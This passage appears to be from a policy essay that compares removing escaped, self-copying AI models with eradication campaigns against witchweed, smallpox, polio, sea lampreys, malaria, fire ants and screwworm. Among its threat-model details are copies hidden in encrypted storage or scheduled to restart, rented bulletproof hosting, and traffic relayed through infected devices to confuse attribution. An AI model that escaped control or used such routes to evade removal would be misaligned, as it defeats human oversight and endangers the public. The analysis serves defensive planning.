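By this standard, defenders could make a good case that no active AI copies were left. Copies that replicated every three days would go through about 30 rounds in three months, and each round would give defenders another chance to detect a break-in or a large transfer. Even a fairly weak monitoring system could therefore provide strong evidence within a year if it could observe some of this activity, but it would provide no such evidence about copies that were not running.

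### Seeds in the soil

Weeds often survive eradication campaigns by lying dormant. Witchweed attaches to the roots of maize and other crops and takes their water and nutrients. Farmers and officials in North and South Carolina have fought it since the 1950s. A single plant can produce 50,000 seeds, each about the size of a speck of dust, which can survive in the soil for up to 15 years. The seeds germinate only when they detect chemicals from the roots of a suitable host, so a field with no witchweed plants may still be full of seeds.

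The campaign's workers kill seeds they cannot see by injecting ethylene gas into the soil. The gas makes the seeds germinate without a host, and the seedlings die. *Witchweed Eradication Program in North and South Carolina* (2020), from the US agriculture department's plant and animal health agency (APHIS), calls this "suicidal germination". Workers also use herbicides to kill growing plants before they produce more seeds.

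The campaign against witchweed has cleared nearly all the infested land, but the last 1 percent has taken more than two decades. APHIS (2003) announced in a factsheet that eradication was "within reach", with 99 percent of the infested land clear. Seven years later, WSSA's *50-Year War Against Witchweed May Be Nearing Its Final Skirmish* (2010) gave much the same figure. By the autumn of 2025, the regulated area had fallen from 440,226 acres to 2,530, according to APHIS's *PPQ 2025 Annual Report*. Inspectors surveyed more than 20,000 acres that year and found four acres of new or returning infestation.

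More than half of the regulated land may have no witchweed on it. In 2024, about 1,350 acres were sites that officials had released from treatment but still surveyed to make sure no seeds remained (APHIS, *2024 Witchweed Regulated Area*, 2024). Much of the work that dormancy creates is checking land like this, where officials may already have succeeded. But if no plant in a field produces seeds and none arrive from elsewhere, the last seed should be dead after about 15 years, and officials can probably stop checking that field.

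### Stored smallpox

People can also deliberately keep a threat dormant. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England. Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the building, caught it and died on 11 September. She infected her mother, who survived. Mortimer (2018), reviewing a book on the outbreak, writes that the laboratory was inadequate and that the research should already have stopped.

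Health officials then reduced the number of laboratories holding the virus from 76 to 6 by May 1980. Only two are now known to have stocks, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO inspects both every two years. Its inspectors visited the Russian laboratory in November 2025 and the American one the following spring, according to WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports*.

The World Health Assembly resolved in 1996 to destroy the remaining stocks of smallpox virus by 1999, but let the date pass. In 2024 it endorsed keeping them for research into treatments and vaccines, and plans to review the question by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

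Destroying the stocks in the two freezers would no longer make a return of smallpox impossible. In a report for the 2019 assembly, WHO acknowledged that laboratories could now create the virus from publicly available information. *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* notes that in 2017 researchers had already produced horsepox, a related virus, from its genetic sequence. Smallpox remains eradicated because nobody is catching it.

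### Saved weights

Officials can wait 15 years for witchweed seeds to die, but no waiting period would be long enough to show that saved weights files were gone. A dormant file does not age, and although the drive that holds it will eventually fail, anybody can make a perfect copy before then.

Files are easier to find than seeds in one respect, because security software can read a file that isn't running. Defenders could therefore search the storage of every machine they could access. A cloud company could look for a known model across its customers' unencrypted files, if the law allowed it. But neither search would reach an encrypted archive or a drive in somebody's drawer, and defenders have no equivalent of ethylene to expose a stored model.

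A stored file also can't restart by itself. A person or a program already on the machine has to run it. A copy that an escaped AI had scheduled to restart in six months would be much more dangerous than the same file on a researcher's disk. An old model might also have more trouble spreading when it returned, because owners would have patched their machines and defenders would have better tools. However, Guan and colleagues' worm exploited flaws discovered after its model was trained, so a model's age would be only partial protection.

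If the developer had never published the weights, defenders could aim for an outcome similar to the one for smallpox. They would try to trace every stolen copy and have it destroyed, while the developer kept the original under guard. They could never be certain that they had found every copy, but they would have a limited number of thefts to investigate.

No such list is possible for weights that are already public, because thousands of people may have downloaded them lawfully and shared them. Defenders could only claim that they had found no copies running outside human control for a stated period, using searches with a stated chance of detecting them. Such a claim would be useful but would describe only the recent past, since somebody could release the model again the next day.

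They would also need to know whether a new outbreak came from a survivor, which would mean the search had missed something, or from a fresh release. In the Galápagos, people have repeatedly put goats back on cleared islands, sometimes for food and sometimes to protest fishing rules. Carrion and colleagues could tell these goats from survivors by their coats or by fishermen's reports. Fresh and surviving copies of an AI model might have identical weights, so investigators would have to look at other traces, such as notes that copies had passed on.

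Quick detection can make such a return much cheaper to remove than the original outbreak. When six goats reappeared on Santiago in 2009, monitoring the island and removing them cost $32,393, about half a percent of what the first campaign had cost. An escaped AI could spread much faster than goats, which breed slowly and cannot easily leave an island, so defenders would have much less time to catch a new outbreak while it was still that small.

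## Safe havens and countries that do not cooperate

The goats on Santiago all lived under one government, which wanted to remove them. AI copies could run in nearly 200 countries, and defenders in one country usually have no authority to delete files in another. If even one government could not or would not remove the copies in its country, they could spread back to countries that had already removed theirs.

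### The weakest link

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, treats eradication as a "weakest link" game, in which the result depends on the country that does the least. To eradicate smallpox, every country had to immunise about 80 percent of its people. If 189 countries immunised 95 percent and one immunised 70 percent, the average would be well above the threshold, but smallpox would persist in the country that fell short.

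Success in every country is hard to achieve because there are so many countries. If each of 190 countries has a 0.99 probability of success, independently of the others, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.99^190, or about 0.15. For a 90 percent chance of worldwide success, each country's chance of failure could be no higher than about 1 in 1,800.

This is too pessimistic in one respect, because a campaign can return to the countries where it failed. If a second attempt succeeds nine times in ten, the chance of success in each country rises to 99.9 percent and the chance of success in all of them rises to 83 percent, provided the other countries stay clear in the meantime.

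The calculation also treats all countries alike, but the risk is usually concentrated in a few. Suppose that 187 countries are certain to succeed and three each have a 50 percent chance. The average probability is still above 0.99, but the chance that all three succeed is only 12.5 percent. Outside help that raised each of their chances to 90 percent would raise the chance of worldwide success to 73 percent, while spending the same money in the other 187 countries would not change it.

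Help is of little use if a government doesn't want to finish. Barrett's *Eradication versus control* distinguishes two situations. In a coordination game, every country gains by eliminating the disease once all the others have done so, and each needs only an assurance that the rest will act. In a prisoner's dilemma, elimination costs the last country more than it saves there, even though the world would gain. Suppose that removing its last AI copies would cost a country $50 million and prevent $20 million in damage there and $2 billion elsewhere. The country would not finish on its own. Other countries would have to force it or pay it, and a payment of $40 million would leave both sides better off.

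Force is rarely an option, since WHO has no power to punish a country that fails to comply. Paying should be easier, but even the smallpox campaign struggled to raise money. Barrett estimates that the United States alone saved about $150 million a year once it could stop vaccinating, so even if it had covered all the international funding itself, it would have gained about fifty times what it spent. Yet in the first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Barrett suggests that governments hoped others would pay, and that the benefits were too widely spread for anybody to lobby hard for them.

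A country can also be the weakest link even when it wants to eliminate the threat. India stood to gain far more from eliminating smallpox than it would cost, and it tried to do so alone, but Barrett says it lacked the technical and managerial expertise. Many governments would have the same problem with escaped AI, because they have few specialists who could find the copies.

### Polio's last two countries

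When the polio campaign began in 1988, the virus was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year. The campaign was supposed to take 12 years, as *Challenges to global measles eradication* notes. It has since eradicated two of the three types of wild virus, and the third is endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

The table shows confirmed cases of paralysis from this last type. The figures up to 2024 come from WHO (2026), and the 2025 figures come from VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026). The 2026 figures run to 25 October for Afghanistan (ABC Color, *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio*, 2026) and to 1 December for Pakistan (IANS, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa*, 2026).

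| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | 12 | 0 | 33 |
| 2019 | 29 | 147 | 0 | 176 |
| 2020 | 56 | 84 | 0 | 140 |
| 2021 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2022 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 30 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 0 | 99 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 0 | 52 |
| 2026 (incomplete) | 42 | 11 | 0 | 53 |

In 2021 there were only six cases of wild polio in the world, but one was in Malawi, in a region that had been free of it. The virus had come from Pakistan, and it paralysed eight people in neighbouring Mozambique the following year. Earlier, in 2003, the Nigerian state of Kano suspended vaccination for about 11 months over rumours that the vaccine caused infertility. Polio then spread from northern Nigeria to about 20 countries that had been rid of it.

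Polio is not much more contagious than smallpox. Barrett puts its R0 at about 6, which implies a vaccination threshold of 83 percent. But polio is far harder to detect, because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the 12 cases in 2023 imply roughly 2,400 infections. A cluster of 200 infections has a 37 percent chance of paralysing nobody (0.995^200), and even a cluster of 600 would go unnoticed about one time in 20.

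Health workers partly make up for this by testing sewage. WHO reported 65 positive samples from sewage and from people without paralysis in 2022 and 190 in 2023, while the number of cases fell. In 2024 there were 773 positive samples, and cases rose to 99. More testing may account for some of the increase, but positive samples rose a year before cases did. A positive sewage sample shows that somebody in a district is infected, but not who. Internet providers could similarly monitor a neighbourhood's combined traffic for AI copies before searching individual machines.

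Vaccinators also need access to every home. The Taliban restricted and sometimes banned polio vaccination during their insurgency. They allowed national campaigns after taking power in 2021, but in the autumn of 2024 they stopped vaccinators from going house to house, so parents now have to bring their children to a mosque or another site. In November 2026 the Taliban announced a national campaign to reach 12.8 million children.

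Afghan health authorities blame the rise in 2026 on refugees returning from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Their return may explain part of the rise, but Pakistan's cases fell by about two-thirds. The ban on house-to-house vaccination seems a better explanation, because the number of unvaccinated young children grows every year. But it can't explain all of the rise either, since positive samples in Afghanistan almost tripled in 2023, before the ban.

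Pakistan's government supports polio vaccination, but armed groups oppose it. Arab News' *Pakistan to launch last nationwide polio vaccination campaign of this year* (2026) describes plans for 400,000 workers to visit the homes of 45 million children in one week of December, at the same time as a drive in Afghanistan. Between September and November, gunmen killed four police officers assigned to protect vaccinators and kidnapped five campaign workers. Most of these attacks took place in one province, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, which also had nine of Pakistan's 11 polio cases in 2026. Eradication can thus fail because of a few districts that a willing government doesn't fully control.

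Militants falsely claim that the vaccine is a Western plot to sterilise Muslim children. The CIA made suspicion of vaccinators easier to spread in 2011, when it used a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in Abbottabad in its search for Osama bin Laden. A foreign program that searched a country's computers for AI copies would arouse similar suspicion, and with better reason, because an intelligence agency could easily use it to steal data.

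People who control access to the last infected places can also ask for something in return for letting others in. In 2012 a militant commander in North Waziristan, a district on the Afghan border, banned polio vaccination until the United States stopped its drone strikes. A government that hosted some of the last AI copies might likewise ask for money or an end to sanctions.

WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives 2026 as the target for stopping wild polio in the two endemic countries and 2028 for stopping outbreaks of the main type of vaccine-derived virus. The 2026 target now looks out of reach.

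These outbreaks are a side effect of the campaign. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children excrete. Where few other children are immune, the virus can spread for months and regain its ability to paralyse. By February 2026, WHO had counted 225 cases from vaccine-derived virus for 2025, more than four times the number from wild virus. About three-quarters were in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Yemen and Chad.

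In 2016 health agencies removed type 2, the source of most of these outbreaks, from the routine oral polio vaccine. Outbreaks continued, partly because children born afterwards had little protection against type 2. Health workers often had to use live type 2 vaccine again to stop the outbreaks, which risked starting new ones. Defenders who released self-copying AI to hunt an escaped AI would take a similar risk, especially on networks that nobody supervised.

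### Cooperation between enemies

CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* presents the smallpox campaign as an example of how competing powers can cooperate. The Soviet Union supplied much of the vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led the WHO campaign. Both countries had eliminated smallpox at home but were still paying to keep it out, so both would save money if it were eradicated worldwide.

However, the Soviet Union was also preparing to use smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in its biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, said the country had stockpiled the virus by the ton. Eradication succeeded anyway, because the virus stayed in storage. A government could similarly help remove escaped AI copies while keeping the same model for its own use. Other governments would then depend on its ability to contain the model.

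Warring sides have also paused fighting to let health workers control disease. From 1985, the government and guerrillas in El Salvador observed brief truces each year so that health workers could vaccinate children. In 1995, former US President Jimmy Carter negotiated a ceasefire in Sudan's civil war that lasted almost six months, during which health workers distributed water filters against Guinea worm. After vaccine-derived polio paralysed a baby in Gaza in 2024, Israel and Hamas agreed to local pauses in the fighting, and health workers vaccinated about 560,000 children in the first round. WHO's data sheet lists no further cases there, and the last positive sewage sample dates from March 2025.

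These truces were limited in time and area, and neither side gave up much by letting health workers vaccinate children. Removing AI copies might require searching government and military networks, and no country would let a rival do that. Each government could search its own networks with a tool that all had inspected, but the others would have to trust its report. The Sudanese ceasefire also gave health workers months, whereas a population of AI copies might double every few days while diplomats negotiated.

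### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some companies, known as bulletproof hosts, rent out servers and deliberately ignore complaints about what their customers do with them. If a server is attacking other computers, a normal host disconnects it, but a bulletproof host may instead warn the customer or give the server a new internet address. An escaped AI with access to money could rent these servers, as criminals do.

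Western governments tried to put several of these companies out of business in 2025. In February the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that had hosted the LockBit ransomware gang, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers. In May the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, but the company moved its equipment and internet addresses to new businesses and kept operating. In July the United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a host in St Petersburg. Aeza also began moving its business to new companies, and in November the United States and Britain sanctioned one of them, a company registered in Britain. The same month, Dutch police seized about 250 servers from another host, taking thousands of customers' virtual servers offline.

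Sanctions made it harder for these companies to use Western banks and suppliers but did not switch off any machines in Russia. The seizures removed machines, but only in countries whose police were willing to act. The action against Kimwolf in March 2026 had the same limit.

Russia can act against such companies when it wants to. In April 2025 its police arrested Aeza's leaders, reportedly over the hosting of a Russian online drug market. But Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. The United States charged Evgeniy Bogachev in 2014 with running GameOver Zeus, and he remains free despite a $3 million reward. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the REvil ransomware gang at the request of the United States. It invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation soon ended.

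Neighbouring networks can sometimes isolate a host without its government's help. In November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian company that hosted the control servers of several large botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost at once and took months to recover. AI copies with their own weights would keep running after being disconnected, but they could not spread beyond the isolated network unless they found another route out.

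### Who gets the blame

Before governments can cooperate against an escaped AI, they have to agree that no government is behind the attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which the research organisation RAND ran four times with different groups. The 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former US government officials and most of the rest were analysts, played the president's senior security advisers.

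In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. By then investigators had established that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks as fast as possible. Smith and colleagues report that participants saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

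Wrongly blaming a country for an attack in the first week could ruin the cooperation needed in the second. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the source could stay unknown for that long, since OpenAI took nine days to trace it to its own agents. An AI could also relay its traffic through infected television boxes, making an attack appear to come from whichever country had the most of them.

The participants identified some steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. All four groups also wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI.

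The exercise is good evidence that American officials and analysts would find this choice difficult, but weaker evidence about how the crisis would end, because nobody played the Chinese government and participants were told in the second half that an AI was responsible. In a real crisis, a government might suspect that a rival had released the AI deliberately and was only pretending to have lost control of it.

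### Whether a state would shelter escaped AI

States tolerate cybercriminals who do little damage at home. Many ransomware programs check a computer's language settings and do not run if it is set to Russian. The first version of Conficker did not infect machines with a Ukrainian keyboard. An AI population that took over any suitable machine would give its host country no such protection. NotPetya, a destructive worm that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, was aimed at Ukraine in 2017 but also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

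A state would have more reason to shelter an AI that avoided domestic targets or gave the state stolen information. A capable AI might work this out for itself, or a criminal might instruct it to behave this way, but nobody has tested either possibility. For now, a state seems more likely to fail to remove the copies because it lacks specialists, as India did with smallpox, or has more urgent problems.

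Governments might also keep some copies on purpose. Participants in the RAND exercise thought it would be valuable to capture and analyse versions of the rogue AI, and security agencies in other countries would presumably want to do the same. Captured copies could help defenders find weaknesses, but each one could also escape from storage.

Governments' willingness to cooperate against escaped AI would depend on how evenly they shared the danger. Barrett gives the example of SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003. WHO issued travel warnings that put great pressure on the affected countries, and member states then formally approved its authority to issue them. Barrett attributes this partly to the fact that everyone was susceptible and nobody had a vaccine. AI copies that damaged hospitals and power supplies everywhere could have a similar effect. If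 the copies mainly stole from banks in a few countries, other governments would have little reason to act.

Cooperation could also weaken as it succeeded. Barrett notes that when one country controls a disease better, its neighbours import fewer infections and so have less reason to control it themselves. If most countries had removed their AI copies, the other countries might see few attacks and lose interest, as internet providers did with Conficker.

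Governments could also have little interest in cooperating at the start. An escaped AI would be easiest to remove while it was running in only a few countries, but governments elsewhere would not yet have suffered any damage and might not believe that they were in danger too.

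## Settling for permanent suppression

Defenders can fall back on suppression when some governments never join an eradication campaign or no method reaches the last survivors. Several countries have suppressed pests for decades, and their records show what this costs and what happens when it lapses.

### What an attempt at zero is worth

Suppose suppression costs C a year, including the damage the survivors still do. At a discount rate of r, all the future costs are worth C/r today. For $10 million a year at 4 percent, that is $250 million, the sum that would earn $10 million a year in interest forever.

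An eradication attempt costs K and succeeds with probability p. K is spent either way, but the yearly cost of suppression ends only if the attempt succeeds. The attempt saves pC/r on average, so it is worth making if K is less than that. In the example, an attempt with a 50 percent chance of success is worth up to $125 million, and one with a 10 percent chance up to $25 million.

The formula assumes that eradication works at once. If it takes 20 years and suppression has to continue in the meantime, the saving is worth less than half as much today, and the limit at even odds falls from $125 million to about $57 million. It also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the problem as it was, but failure can leave a resistant population behind.

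A campaign should stop aiming at zero when no available plan costs less than pC/r. The hardest number to estimate is usually p.

### Sea lampreys in the Great Lakes

The sea lamprey is an Atlantic fish that attaches itself to other fish and feeds on their blood. It spread across the Great Lakes through a canal around Niagara Falls. Lake trout catches fell by 98 percent after it arrived, as Caroffino and Siefkes (2026) recount in *Stifling a sea lamprey comeback*. The United States and Canada have reduced lampreys to about a tenth of their peak of nearly 2.5 million, according to the Great Lakes Fishery Commission's *Noxious Sea Lampreys Took Advantage of COVID-19 Pandemic, New Study Finds* (2025).

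Crews treat streams with lampricide, a chemical that kills lampreys but few other fish. Lamprey larvae spend three to six years buried in the stream beds before they swim down to the lakes, so one treatment can remove several years' young. But Caroffino and Siefkes, who work for agencies involved in the programme, write that present methods cannot eradicate the species.

The programme costs around $20 million a year, according to an older report by Wisconsin Public Radio. At a 4 percent discount rate, paying that indefinitely is equivalent to spending $500 million today, so a plan with a 10 percent chance of eradication would be worth $50 million. Nobody has such a plan, and the two countries continue to pay for suppression.

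Travel restrictions during the pandemic cut lamprey treatments to about a third of the usual number in 2020 and three-quarters in 2021. Lamprey numbers in Lake Ontario, where the disruption was greatest, then rose more than tenfold. Caroffino and Siefkes put the resulting economic loss across all the lakes at nearly $270 million, almost seven times the control programme's whole budget for two years.

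The evidence that sea lampreys rebounded is stronger than the evidence that the rebound did damage. In *Sea Lamprey control reduction during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Marcy-Quay, Lewandoski and colleagues (2025) found that reduced treatment was only weakly associated with lamprey wounds on lake trout. They did find an increase in wounds in Lake Ontario when they combined data from several fish species.

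The Maritime Executive reported that lampreys were above the commission's target in every lake by 2024. *Sea Lamprey population down in Great Lakes except Lake Erie* (Sarnia News Today, 2026) gives the latest estimates of adult lampreys.

| Lake | Target | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 10,421 | 40,610 | 29,767 |
| Michigan | 20,526 | 21,273 | 20,211 |
| Huron | 31,274 | 44,591 | 29,602 |
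| Erie | 3,263 | 803 | 923 |
| Ontario | 14,065 | 11,584 | 7,281 |

Two poor years of treatment took about five years to undo in most of the lakes, and Lake Superior still has nearly three times its target number of lamprey. Wisconsin has cut the lake trout harvest there because trout are declining while lamprey numbers are high, according to Great Lakes Now's *Lake trout harvest in Lake Superior scaled back* (2026).

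Lampreys are fairly easy to suppress because crews know which streams to treat and lampricide still works after more than six decades. Even so, researchers are trying to improve it in case lampreys evolve resistance, according to Michigan Public's *Invasive sea lamprey numbers declining across nearly all Great Lakes* (2026).

### The end of the malaria campaign

In 1955 the World Health Assembly launched a campaign to eradicate malaria. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) gives its history. Teams sprayed the inside walls of houses with DDT, which stayed effective for months and killed mosquitoes that rested there. Infections in people would die out if too few mosquitoes lived long enough to pass on the parasite, so the teams did not have to kill them all. Planners allowed four or five years of spraying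 for this and three more years to find the remaining cases.

Mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant to DDT by 1951. Supporters of the malaria eradication campaign argued for haste because the world might soon lose its best weapon. The argument was reasonable, but it depended on finishing quickly, and nobody knew how to stop transmission in tropical Africa. WHO discouraged older methods, such as draining marshes, as distractions from eradication, so programmes had little else to use when mosquitoes in southern Mexico began avoiding the insecticide. Malaria parasites were also becoming resistant to chloroquine, the main drug.

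The United States, which had provided more than 85 percent of the money in WHO's special malaria account, stopped contributing in 1963. That year Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, recorded fewer than 20 cases of malaria. Its surveillance system then failed to respond to four years of worsening figures, and an epidemic in 1968 and 1969 infected about half a million people. In 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted that eradication was not yet feasible in some regions and recommended control there instead.

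Malaria control suffered once eradication was no longer the goal. Donors had agreed to fund a temporary campaign, and many did not want to pay for control indefinitely. UNICEF and other agencies moved their support to general health programmes, and insecticide prices rose. In the mid-1970s, severe epidemics struck the Indian subcontinent and Turkey.

The campaign did have lasting results. *The Global Health System* credits it with considerable success in 25 countries, most of them relatively rich or islands. *A sticky situation* describes malaria elimination as unexpectedly stable once achieved. Sri Lanka eventually eliminated the disease too, and WHO certified the country malaria-free in 2016.

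This suggests that clearing some regions completely can be worth more than keeping numbers low everywhere. However, the countries that eliminated malaria often had better health services, which may be why it didn't return. AI copies would also be able to return more easily than malaria.

### Fire ants in the United States and Australia

The red imported fire ant, a South American species with a painful and occasionally fatal sting, reached Alabama in the first half of the twentieth century. Congress set up a programme against it in 1957, according to Williams's *The Development of Toxic Baits*. Over 11 years, the government spent nearly $200 million spreading a poison called mirex over some 77,000 square miles, but the ants nearly doubled their range, according to Nautilus. Mirex turned out to be carcinogenic and built up in wildlife and people. By 2010 the ants infested more than 320 million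 acres in 13 states and Puerto Rico, and researchers at the US agriculture department's research agency (USDA-ARS) were suppressing them with baits and natural enemies. Nautilus puts their cost to the country at $6 billion a year.

Australia is still trying to eradicate the same species. Officials discovered it near Brisbane in 2001, probably about nine years after it arrived. Scott-Orr, Gruber and Zacharin (2021), in *National Red Imported Fire Ant Eradication Program Strategic Review*, describe how the programme reduced the ants so far by 2003 that governments expected success and cut its funding severely. The ants came back, and by 2021 the control area had grown to 750,000 hectares, whereas the infestation in 2001 covered at most 71,000. Even so, the programme slowed the ants' spread to about 5 kilometres a year, compared with at least 48 in the United States.

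Scott-Orr and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of three options. The table adds together their figures for the national programme and for Queensland and other local bodies.

| Option | Yearly cost (A$ million) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Eradicate | 300 to 550 | No fire ants in south-east Queensland by 2032 |
| Contain | 300 to 600 or more | Ants confined to south-east Queensland |
| Wind down | Up to 2,000 in damage | Uncontrolled spread across Australia |

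Containment would cost about as much each year as eradication, because crews would have to keep treating a wide ring around an infestation that never shrank. Attempting eradication would therefore cost little extra, and by the formula even a small chance of success would justify it. The reviewers recommended the attempt, but they called their costs rough estimates and said it was unclear whether eradication was technically feasible. Only about half of all attempts to eradicate ants succeed, and this one is the largest ever.

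They also warned that if the ants spread beyond south-east Queensland, "any hope of eradication will be lost forever". A government that settles for suppression may therefore be unable to switch to eradication later.

Australia chose eradication, but The Australia Institute (2024), a think tank, argued that governments were paying less than the reviewers had advised. The consultancy GHD's *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (2026) rated the programme "Amber" because success still appeared feasible but treatment was behind target and funding after 2027 was uncertain. The rating is weak evidence of whether the ants can be eradicated, since technical feasibility was outside GHD's remit.

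In November 2026 fire ants still infested about 700,000 hectares of Queensland, and officials were treating a new infestation in Sydney, according to Head Topics' *Multiple-queen fire ant colony found in Auburn as NSW scales up response*. The same report notes that Australia has eradicated seven other incursions, all linked to ports and airports. The country can evidently eradicate fire ants when it finds them early, but it is doubtful whether it can eradicate the Queensland infestation, which had years to grow.

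### Screwworm and the sterile-insect method

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat living flesh and, untreated, can kill a cow or a dog. According to Texas Public Radio's *Here's where things stand with New World screwworm in Texas* (2026), females mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male has no offspring. Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), saw this as a weakness. Factories could breed huge numbers of flies and sterilise them with radiation, and aircraft could release them.

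Knipling worked out the effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose there are N wild females and N wild males, and planes release S sterile males each generation. If all the males compete equally, a share N/(N + S) of the females mate with fertile males. If each of those females leaves λ daughters, the next generation has λN × N/(N + S) females.

The table starts with one million wild females, five daughters per fertile mating and nine million sterile males per generation. The last column shows the same population under an insecticide that kills 90 percent of each generation.

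| Generation | Wild females, sterile releases | Sterile males per wild male | Wild females, insecticide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 18 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 131,579 | 68 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 9,480 | 949 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 180,000 | 62,500 |
| 5 | 0 | | 31,250 |

Both methods halve the population at first. The insecticide keeps halving it each generation and takes 20 generations to reduce it to a single female. The sterile males cut it by a larger fraction each generation because they increasingly outnumber the wild males. Sterile flies are therefore most effective against the last screwworms, whereas hunters on the Galápagos found the last goats the most expensive to remove.

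The method also fails abruptly. The population shrinks only if sterile males outnumber wild ones by more than λ − 1 to one, here four to one. With three million sterile males instead of nine million, the million females grow to 1.25 million and then 1.84 million. A factory's output may therefore end one outbreak but have little effect on another only a few times larger.

Sterile flies cleared the screwworm from the United States by 1966. The campaign then moved south through Mexico and Central America, and planners maintained a barrier of sterile flies in Panama, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). Panama is narrow, so aircraft had far less ground to cover there than along the Mexican border. But the releases had to continue indefinitely because the fly still lived in South America.

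The barrier failed in 2023, when cases surged in Panama. KEDT reports that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization blames several factors, including illegal livestock trade and gaps in surveillance. The fly moved north through Central America and Mexico faster than governments could expand production of sterile flies. In August 2025 the Panama plant could make 100 million flies a week, Mexico's plant was not yet open, and USDA (2025) had only just announced one for Texas. On 27 December, inspectors identified a case about 197 miles from the US border. In the Texas Department of Agriculture's *Commissioner Miller Calls for Vigilance After Latest New World Screwworm Detection*, the state's agriculture commissioner said that the northward spread "has been halted".

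The screwworm reached Texas in June 2026. New infestations fell to four in August and three in September. Sonja Swiger, an entomologist at Texas A&M, thinks infestations fell because the summer was too hot and dry for the fly, according to Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026). New infestations then rose to 36 in October and 104 in the first 29 days of November, bringing the total since June to 191 across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

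Two plants, in Panama and Mexico, now produce about 200 million sterile flies a week. When USDA moved some releases from Texas to Arizona and New Mexico, more cases appeared in South Texas. This fits Knipling's model, because flies spread over a larger area may no longer outnumber the wild ones by enough anywhere, but cooler weather could also explain the increase. The Texas plant should open in April 2027 and cost about $600 million. Sandra Leyendecker, a regional director of the state's animal health agency, hopes there will be enough flies by late 2027 "if everything goes as planned".

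At 4 percent, $600 million is equivalent to $24 million a year forever. Extra spending on that scale in Panama might have been a bargain, but it would have been hard to defend while the barrier held and North America had no cases.

AI copies do not mate, so the method has no direct counterpart, but something similar might work if copies sought each other out to share notes. If defenders ran 9,000 false copies among 1,000 real ones, 90 percent of random contacts would be with false copies. If defenders then removed all but 100 of the real copies, that share would rise to about 99 percent. The false copies could disrupt cooperation, but a real copy with its own weights could still reproduce alone.

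### Whether a suppressed AI population would stay tolerable

Lampreys multiplied about tenfold in Lake Ontario after two years of reduced treatment. AI copies that doubled every three days would multiply tenfold in ten days without removals, so a budget dispute lasting a few weeks could undo most of a long campaign. Suppressing AI copies would therefore need uninterrupted funding and staffing, which neither the lamprey programme nor the malaria campaign maintained.

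If the yearly cost of suppression and damage grows at a rate g, the present value of all future costs is C/(r − g). With 3 percent growth, the $10 million yearly cost in the first example has a present value of $1 billion instead of $250 million, so an eradication attempt is worth four times as much. If the cost grows at or above the discount rate, the present value is infinite. Nobody can forecast such growth forever, and people disagree about whether fugitive AI copies would become more dangerous.

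One participant in an online debate about autonomous replication argued that escaped AIs would fall behind. They would have to keep people from finding them and shutting them down. To stay important, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If they grew rich enough to buy more, they would have to deceive the police and everyone they dealt with. Meanwhile, companies would be running millions of other models, some of them on sensitive work such as AI research, where a model with bad aims could do more harm than an escaped one. The argument covers models of roughly human ability or slightly above, and the participant agreed that escaped superintelligences would be terrible.

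Another participant added an economic reason. Companies that run AI legally will compete to sell the same services, which should push prices down towards the cost of computing power and leave an escaped AI unable to earn enough to cover its costs. This is a good point about copies that rent servers, but it doesn't apply to copies on hijacked machines.

One objection to the main argument is that escaped AIs need not do their own research. When a developer publishes a better open-weight model, they could download it and switch to it. They would then stay roughly the same distance behind the leading companies instead of falling further behind each year. But the new model would have to fit on the machines they controlled, and it might have different aims or refuse the work. An AI that wanted to preserve its own aims would therefore have a reason not to replace itself. A criminal's worm could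 switch models without this problem if somebody had removed the new model's safety training.

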